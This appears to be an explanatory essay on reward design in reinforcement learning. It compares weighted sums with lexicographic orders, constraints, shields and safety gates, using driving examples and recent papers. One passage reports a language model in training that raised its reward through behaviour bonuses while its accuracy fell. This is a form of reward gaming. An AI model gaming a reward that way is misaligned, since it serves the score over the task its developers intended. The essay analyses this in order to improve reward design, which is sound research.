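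Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can discourage exploration and make the problem hard to solve numerically. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

Rare, large penalties also make returns noisy. If one drive in 10,000 ends in a crash that subtracts 100,000 points, the average crash penalty is 10 points per drive, but the standard deviation is about 1,000. Estimating that average to within about one point takes roughly a million drives. This noise would make it hard for the learner to detect a change in driving that gains two points of progress.

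Less important objectives can disappear in the same way. With weights of 441, 21 and 1, a perfect 20-step run earns 9,260 points, of which comfort contributes 20. A 1 per cent error in the learner's estimate of that return is more than four times the difference between the smoothest ride and the roughest. With weights in the trillions, comfort may not register at all, because the number format common in neural networks keeps only about seven significant digits.

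### Phasing the penalties in

A designer can reduce these problems by letting the learner master the task before the full penalties apply. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, split the reward into a task part and a behaviour part, which covers matters such as energy use and jerk:

reward = (1 − w) × task + w × behaviour

Training starts with w = 0. Once the task reward stops improving, w rises to its final value. The program stores the two parts of the reward separately, so it can recalculate the reward for earlier experience with the new weight instead of discarding it.

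Freitag and colleagues compared this approach with training on the full reward from the start, using two learning algorithms and three training runs per setting. On four robot-arm tasks with a final weight of 0.25, average success rose from 62.1 to 97.6 per cent. For a mobile robot, it rose from 52.4 to 65.8 per cent. On 12 further control tasks, the average task reward rose from 0.419 to 0.594, and the combined reward from 0.637 to 0.690.

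In the robot-arm experiments, a behaviour weight of only 0.25 considerably reduced success when it applied from the start. At higher weights, success also fell with phasing, but it stayed well above the level without phasing. The combined reward was sometimes lower with phasing, mostly on tasks the agent had not really learned, where it could do well by collecting the behaviour reward alone.

For a car, phasing in penalties does more to prevent an early learner from staying parked than to keep the objectives in order of priority. The final reward is the same with or without phasing, so if the final weights allow 30 steps of progress to make up for an unsafe manoeuvre, an ideal learner will still make that trade. The experiments also phased in penalties on style, such as jerky movement, rather than large penalties for collisions. A car that learns to make progress before it learns to keep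 its distance will practise dangerous driving first. That is acceptable in a simulator, but the car has to unlearn those habits before it drives on a road.

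## Rewards that do not add the objectives up

These rewards are still weighted sums, whether or not they are phased in. Other methods keep the objectives separate. A learner can compare actions on one objective at a time, stay within a limit on danger, choose only among actions that a search has cleared, or lose its whole reward after a safety failure.

### One objective at a time

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend Q-learning to a strict priority order. Instead of one table of estimates Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s, their version keeps one table per objective, with Q₁ for the most important. A car using it would do the following at every step:

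1. With a small probability, which shrinks during training, pick an action at random to keep exploring.
2. Otherwise, start with all the actions, look up Q₁, and discard every action whose value is more than a tolerance τ below the best.
3. Do the same with Q₂ for the actions that remain, then Q₃, and so on. Pick at random among the survivors.
4. Take the action, receive one reward per objective, and update every table.

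Suppose the car behind the delivery van has three options, with these invented estimates:

| Action | Expected unsafe steps | Expected progress (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.02 | 30 |
| Creep forward | 0.05 | 34 |
| Squeeze past | 3 | 60 |

With a tolerance of 0.1 unsafe steps, waiting and creeping forward pass the safety filter, and the car then chooses creeping forward because it makes more progress. The filter rejects squeezing past whether it gains 60 metres or 60,000, because the car compares progress only among the actions that pass.

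The update for objective i is

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Qᵢ(s, a) + α·[rᵢ + γᵢ·max Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

where α is the learning rate and s′ is the next state. The maximum covers only the actions a′ that survive the filters of the more important objectives. Without this restriction, the progress table would count on squeezing past later, which the safety filter will not allow.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the tables lead to a lexicographically best policy if, among other conditions, the states and actions are finite, the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and τ is smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. The last condition presumably means the smallest difference above zero, because read literally it would make the lower objectives useless. If no two actions tie, a tolerance this small leaves only one action after the first filter, and if two do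 tie, the smallest difference is zero and no tolerance qualifies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can generally know this limit in advance.

For a larger tolerance, they prove that the final policy loses at most τ/(1 − γ) on each of the two most important objectives. A tolerance of 0.1 unsafe steps per decision can therefore add up to 2 discounted unsafe steps over a run at γ = 0.95, and to 10 at γ = 0.99. The guarantee covers only the final policy, so the car may drive dangerously while it learns.

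A table cannot list every possible steering angle. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for such continuous actions that learns the most important task first and restricts each later task to actions that are nearly optimal for the earlier ones. The paper writes the result as a sum in which a permitted action adds 0 to the value of the least important task and a forbidden one adds minus infinity, so no finite reward can make up for it. This penalty depends on an action's estimated consequences over the rest of the run, which avoids the problem of a one-off penalty that later rewards outweigh. But the estimates are learned, and an error in them can permit a dangerous action.

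### How a threshold can stop the car from arriving

A designer may want to limit unsafe steps to three rather than minimize them. *Thresholded* lexicographic methods allow this by ignoring any improvement in an objective beyond a set level. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) examine the usual learning algorithm for these methods, which dates from 1998. The algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, because the equation that justifies Q-learning does not hold when objectives are ordered this way.

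One known fault is that the algorithm ignores rewards already received. If the limit is three unsafe steps, a car that has already taken two has one left. But the algorithm compares only the future unsafe steps in its table with the full limit, so the car may take three more. Adding the count so far to the state would correct this but make the table larger.

Tercan and Prabhu identify another class of tasks where the algorithm fails. In these tasks, the top objective is to reach a goal and the lower ones depend on the route. In an invented example, a car earns 1 for arriving, with no discounting. Arriving ranks first and saving fuel ranks second. At the stop line, setting off and waiting one step both have a value of 1, because the car can still set off after waiting. Both actions pass the first filter, and waiting uses less fuel, so the car waits. The same is true at every later step, so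 the car never leaves.

Discounting breaks the tie, but the tolerance can still keep the car at the line forever. If setting off brings the car to its goal at once, for a value of 1, and γ is 0.99, then waiting has a value of 0.99, and a tolerance above 0.01 is enough. The bound from Skalse and colleagues allows for this loss, since 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, the entire value of arriving.

To address these difficulties, Tercan and Prabhu drop the tables and adjust the policy directly. Each adjustment improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, in a direction chosen to preserve the more important objectives. They demonstrate the method on benchmark problems and fairly describe it as having the potential to solve the difficulties.

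### A partial order for driving

*Beyond Scalar Rewards: Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Preordered Objectives* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, March 2026) allows some objectives to be unranked relative to each other. Its main hierarchy is a strict order of safety (collisions and leaving the road), risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. In the partly ordered version, risk and lane keeping both rank below safety and above progress, but neither ranks above the other. If one action is better on risk and another is better on lane keeping, neither action eliminates the other.

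The learner, Pr-IQN, estimates for each objective the whole range of returns an action might bring, not just the average. To compare actions, it finds the best return any action offers at each point in the range, from the worst outcomes to the best, and measures how far each action falls short of it on average. If the average shortfalls of two actions differ by less than a tolerance ε, Pr-IQN compares them on the next objective. It uses the same procedure when it updates its estimates.

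The published formulas seem to lose the same information that an average loses, although the comparison is meant to preserve it. The average shortfall of action a is the average of Z*_k minus the average of Z_k(a), where Z_k(a) is the return of a at point k and Z*_k is the best return at that point. The first average is the same for every action, so the difference between two actions is the difference between their average returns, rescaled. A rare crash therefore counts only in proportion to its probability, and the improvement in driving probably comes from the filtering.

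The tests used simulated intersections that had no traffic lights and were not used in training. The weighted-sum learners used the weights from the 2025 driving reward by Abouelazm and colleagues. Density is the number of vehicles present as a share of the maximum, and the figures are percentages.

| Method | Success, density 0.5 | Success, density 0.75 | Success, density 1 | Collisions, density 1 |
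|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.7 | 51.3 | 43.4 | 53.8 |
| Weighted sum, ensemble | 70.4 | 53.2 | 49.8 | 48.5 |
| Strict order, ε = 0.4 | 76.3 | 58.0 | 45.5 | 51.2 |
| Strict order, ε = 0.2 | 81.6 | 67.9 | 63.7 | 35.3 |
| Partial order, ε = 0.2 | 79.7 | 63.0 | 64.2 | 34.3 |

This is some of the most direct evidence that a priority order can beat a weighted sum in driving, though it comes from three training runs per method. In the densest traffic, the weighted-sum learner's success rate had a standard deviation of about 18 points. The partial order did about as well as the strict one when it also applied during training, but otherwise its success rate in the densest traffic fell to 50.3 per cent.

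The tolerance mattered about as much as the order. At ε = 0.4, the strict order was only two points better than the weighted sum in the densest traffic, so the designer must tune the tolerance instead of the weights. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that at ε = 0 the car might stay put. Even with safety at the top of the hierarchy, the best versions crashed in about a third of runs in the densest traffic. The order ranks the car's options, but it doesn't make the car's predictions accurate or guarantee that any option is safe.

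### A weight that changes during training

Constrained learning fits a designer who means "safety first" as a limit. The learner maximises expected progress, provided that the expected number of unsafe events per run, C, is at most d. The usual method subtracts a penalty λ for each unsafe event and adjusts λ, called the *multiplier*, as training goes on:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises while the car exceeds the limit and falls while the car is within it. At any moment the learner maximises a weighted sum, but the designer chooses the limit instead of the weight.

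Suppose the car meets one narrow gap in every run. Squeezing through saves 10, 20, 30 or 40 metres of progress, with equal probability, and counts as one unsafe event. The limit is 0.3 unsafe events per run, η is 20, and the car fully adapts to each new value of λ.

| Round | λ | The car squeezes through if it saves | Unsafe events per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Anything | 1.00 |
| 2 | 14 | 20 metres or more | 0.75 |
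| 3 | 23 | 30 metres or more | 0.50 |
| 4 | 27 | 30 metres or more | 0.50 |
| 5 | 31 | 40 metres | 0.25 |

After that, λ hovers around 30, an exchange rate the learner has found from the traffic. When λ is just below 30, the car exceeds the limit, and when it is just above, the car is safer than it needs to be, so the limit holds only on average over the rounds. Real methods update the car's policy and λ together, with λ changing more slowly.

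A limit on an average still permits violations. The car can meet a limit of 0.3 risks per run by taking one risk in three runs out of ten, or three risks in one run out of ten. It can also take all its risks at the junction where they save the most time, and cyclists there would get no benefit from its caution elsewhere. Some methods, as Skalse and colleagues note, instead limit the *conditional value-at-risk*, which is the average over a chosen share of the worst runs. This penalises several risks in one run more heavily than the same number spread across runs, but it can still permit violations because it is also an average.

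Setting d to zero doesn't ban violations outright. Because C can't be negative, λ never falls, and it rises after every violation. If every moving car carries some risk, λ keeps growing and the designer ends up with very large penalties again. The same happens with any limit that no policy can meet. According to Skalse and colleagues, one advantage of lexicographic learning is that the designer needn't know in advance what level of safety is achievable.

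The two approaches are closely related. Another algorithm from Skalse and colleagues uses multipliers to enforce a lexicographic order. It first improves safety, then improves progress while keeping safety within a small tolerance of the level reached. Each update is a weighted sum of the objectives, with coefficients that change at every step. Tercan and Prabhu point out that a thresholded order can also be turned into a series of constrained problems. The designer adds the limits one by one, in order of importance, until the learner can no longer meet them all.

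### Clearing actions before training

All these learners learn which actions are unsafe by taking them, unless a safety shield like Gu's blocks those actions first. To compute a shield, a program starts with every state in a formal model that isn't a failure. It removes each state in which every action could lead to a failure or to a state already removed, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. In the remaining states, the shield allows only actions that keep the car within those states, whatever the other vehicles in the model do.

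Suppose a car approaches a stopped van along a road divided into cells. At each step, the car changes its speed by at most 1 cell per step, then moves the number of cells given by its new speed. It fails if it runs out of free cells.

| Speed | Free cells needed after one pass | After two passes | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

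At speed 4 with 5 free cells, the car can brake to 3 and have 2 cells left. That looks safe after two passes, but the third detects that the car can't avoid the van from there. At speed 3 with 6 free cells, the car may brake or hold its speed. The shield stops it from accelerating, since that would leave it at speed 4 with only 2 free cells.

The remaining states are the viability kernel of Massiani and colleagues, computed for a model. As long as the car starts in one of them, it cannot fail in the model under any reward, even during its first random attempts. The guarantee may not hold if the real car or traffic behaves differently from the model. For example, if the car needs two steps to lose one unit of speed on a wet road, every table entry for speeds above 1 is too small, unless the designer added enough margin. A designer can guard against unexpected moves by other drivers by letting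 the modelled traffic do almost anything, but the shield may then never let the car turn across traffic.

The search took about half a minute for Gu's intersection, but like other exhaustive searches, it scales poorly with the size of the problem. The agent still uses the reward to choose among the permitted actions, so if the reward breaks the priority order over close passes, a shield that forbids only collisions does not fix it.

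### Zero for a safety failure

A *gate* leaves every action available but cancels the reward if safety fails. Dent (2026), in *HealthCraft*, uses one to grade language models on simulated emergency medicine. The model searches patient records, places orders and arranges transfers, and a grader checks the finished run against a list of criteria C, some of which are safety-critical. The reward is

r = 0 if the run fails any safety-critical criterion

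r = (criteria satisfied)/(all criteria) otherwise

Suppose a task has 11 criteria. A run that satisfies 10 of them but orders a dangerous drug earns 10/11, or 0.91, under a plain average and 0 with the gate. A run that satisfies only 6, including every safety-critical one, earns 0.55 either way. Only the gated reward ranks the second run higher. Because the grader applies the gate once to the whole run, nothing the model does before or after the failure can raise the reward above 0.

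When a model is safe in some runs and not in others, the gate still lets higher scores on the other criteria make up for dangerous errors. The expected reward is the probability of staying safe multiplied by the average score of the safe runs. A model that is always safe and satisfies 80 per cent of the criteria therefore gets 0.8, less than the 0.9 for a model that satisfies every criterion in nine runs out of ten and makes a dangerous error in the tenth. Dent likens the gate to constrained learning with a yes-or-no constraint, but a constrained learner with a limit of zero would reject the second model. The gate also gives the same score to one dangerous error and to five, so a learner that can detect that it has already made one has no incentive to avoid more in the rest of the run.

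Driving rewards can multiply too, but it matters where they do it. *CaRL* (2025) trains driving policies on

r_t = RC_t × (product of penalty factors) − T

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes in the current step. The factors reduce that step's reward for milder infractions. Six serious infractions, such as a collision or a long standstill, end the run. T is 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 for the other four.

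The multiplication happens within each step, and the learner still adds up the rewards from all the steps. Suppose the factor were 0 for any step in which the car is too close to the delivery van. Squeezing past in three such steps would lose the reward for three steps of progress and could gain the reward for another 27. If the same factor applied to the whole run, squeezing past would earn nothing, and waiting would be better as long as it earned anything at all. A penalty factor also has no effect when the car isn't moving along its route, since there is no reward to reduce.

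The result of Knox and colleagues' parked-car test depends on the units used for route completion. If a full route counts as 100, as the word "percentage" suggests, a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 and a parked car earns 0, so crashing scores higher. If a full route counts as 1, the crash earns 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and parking scores higher. In either case, a car that crashes loses the reward for the rest of its route, which deters crashing strongly at the start but weakly near the destination.

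### When the reward comes once per answer

In language-model training, a program often scores each answer once, when the answer is complete. No reward accumulates over steps in that case, so accumulation cannot be the cause if a weighted sum still goes wrong. Two accounts from 2026 describe failures that look similar but have different causes.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a language model with four billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. The reward was the sum of a correctness score and four terms for behaviour. The correctness score, F1, measures word overlap between the model's answer and the right one. The behaviour terms added points for basing the answer on the retrieved text and deducted them for excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. By step 1,000 the training reward was about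 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on separate test questions had fallen from 26.8 per cent at step 500 to 19.9 per cent. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma then doubled the permitted answer length, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma's explanation is that the model receives the behaviour rewards whether or not its answer is right. An invented example shows how this can lower accuracy even if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. Suppose a right answer adds 1 to the reward, and tidy behaviour adds 0.2 to any answer. A model that is untidy but right on 27 questions in 100 averages 0.27. One that is always tidy but right on only 20 averages 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. Its seven extra wrong answers lower its average by only 0.07, while tidiness raises it by 0.20. Because the learner averages over questions, a frequent small gain outweighs a rarer large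 loss here, much as it does when a driving reward accumulates over steps.

The fix was a smooth gate:

reward = F1 + F1·σ(F1)·(behaviour terms)

where σ is a curve that rises from 0.5 at F1 = 0 to 0.73 at F1 = 1. A completely wrong answer now earns nothing for tidiness. In the example, the tidy model falls to 0.23 and the accurate one stays at 0.27, so the ranking is right again.

However, a smooth gate does not always keep correctness first. An answer with F1 = 0.7 and behaviour terms totalling 0.5 receives a reward of 0.93, while an answer with F1 = 0.9 and behaviour terms of zero receives 0.90. If the behaviour penalties totalled more than 1.37, a fully correct answer would receive a lower reward than a wrong one, because the gate cancels a wrong answer's penalties as well as its bonuses.

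Raising the reward for a right answer from 1 to 3 would also restore the ranking in the example. This suggests that changing the weights can fix the fault, whereas Verma argues that it lies in the structure of the sum and that new weights would only move it. The evidence all comes from one developer's own runs. Verma's early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset and later proved misleading, so part of the fall in accuracy could be chance if the two figures come from evaluations of that size. When Verma later removed only the gate, training did not collapse but the results were worse, so the ungated sum may explain the declining accuracy better than it explains the collapse.

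In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. A program scored each valid diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax, readability and faithfulness to the text, and the reward was a weighted sum of the three scores. An invalid diagram usually earned −1. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, which had first been trained on example diagrams, and the scores are averages over its valid diagrams.

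| Weights (syntax, readability, meaning) | Syntax | Readability | Meaning | Valid diagrams out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |

Giving syntax 60 per cent of the weight made the syntax worse. It would be natural to conclude that the heavier weight caused the reward to favour bad syntax, but the scores rule this out. Under the 60 per cent weights, the model trained on them earns

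0.6 × 0.662 + 0.2 × 0.884 + 0.2 × 0.551 = 0.68

per valid diagram, while the model trained on equal weights would earn 0.86. Counting the invalid diagrams at −1, the averages are 0.32 and 0.81. The syntax-heavy reward therefore ranks the two models correctly, and the learner simply failed to find the better behaviour. This isn't an order break, and no check on the reward function alone would have caught it.

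It isn't clear that the weights caused the failure either. With Qwen 2.5 14B, the same change lowered the syntax score only from 0.888 to 0.881, which was not significant. With equal weights but no prior training on diagrams, Llama scored 0.664, almost the same as with the heavy syntax weight. Rombach and colleagues also tested two implementations of the equal-weight reward that should give identical rewards. Without prior training, they produced syntax scores of 0.839 and 0.664. If identical rewards can lead to results that far apart, a single run with different weights is weak evidence of what the weights do.

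They conclude that emphasising one kind of quality does not improve it. For Llama, each of the three emphases did lower the score it was meant to raise. For Qwen, however, giving readability 60 per cent of the weight had the effect expected of an exchange rate. Readability rose from 0.923 to 0.946, a small but significant gain, while syntax fell from 0.888 to 0.812.

### When nearly every attempt fails

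The usual objection to gates is that a learner can't improve if all its attempts score zero. Many methods for training language models sample several answers to the same question and reinforce the ones that score above the group's average. If every answer scores zero, none is above average and the learner gets no guidance. If one attempt in a hundred passes the gate, only 4 per cent of groups of four, the size that Rombach and colleagues used, contain at least one success. If one attempt in four passes, 68 per cent of groups do.

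HealthCraft shows that this is a practical concern. On tasks with several steps, Claude Opus 4.6 fully passed 1 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 passed none. A full pass requires every criterion, so a run can fail without closing the gate. But Dent reports that runs on these tasks seldom got through the gate, even though they often satisfied about half of the criteria. Dent used the gate only for evaluation and warns against training on it as it stands. In a small trial with tasks that call for restraint, models satisfied about 93 per cent of the criteria, many of which require only that the model not take a specific wrong action. Training on such criteria could teach a model to avoid those actions without improving its judgement.

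Verma similarly warns that if correctness is near zero on almost every attempt, the smooth gate stays shut and the behaviour terms provide no training signal. Verma recommends starting with supervised examples, giving partial credit or ordering the tasks from easy to hard before applying a gate.

A designer can also grade the failures by subtracting the share of safety-critical criteria that a run fails, instead of giving every unsafe run 0. Every unsafe run would still score below every safe one, but a run with one dangerous error would score above a run with five, so the learner could improve before it produces its first safe run. It would also have a reason to avoid further errors in a run that has already failed. Grading doesn't remove the trade-off between objectives when outcomes depend on chance.

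The objection applies less to lexicographic learning. In the algorithm of Skalse and colleagues, every step updates every table, so a car that fails its safety objective still learns which actions led to fewer unsafe steps and which brought it closer to its goal. But the safety estimates are noisy early in training, and a strict filter may discard good actions because of differences that aren't real. A larger tolerance keeps more of these actions available but also allows more dangerous ones. A designer could start with a large tolerance and reduce it as the estimates improve, though the car would then take more risks early in training.
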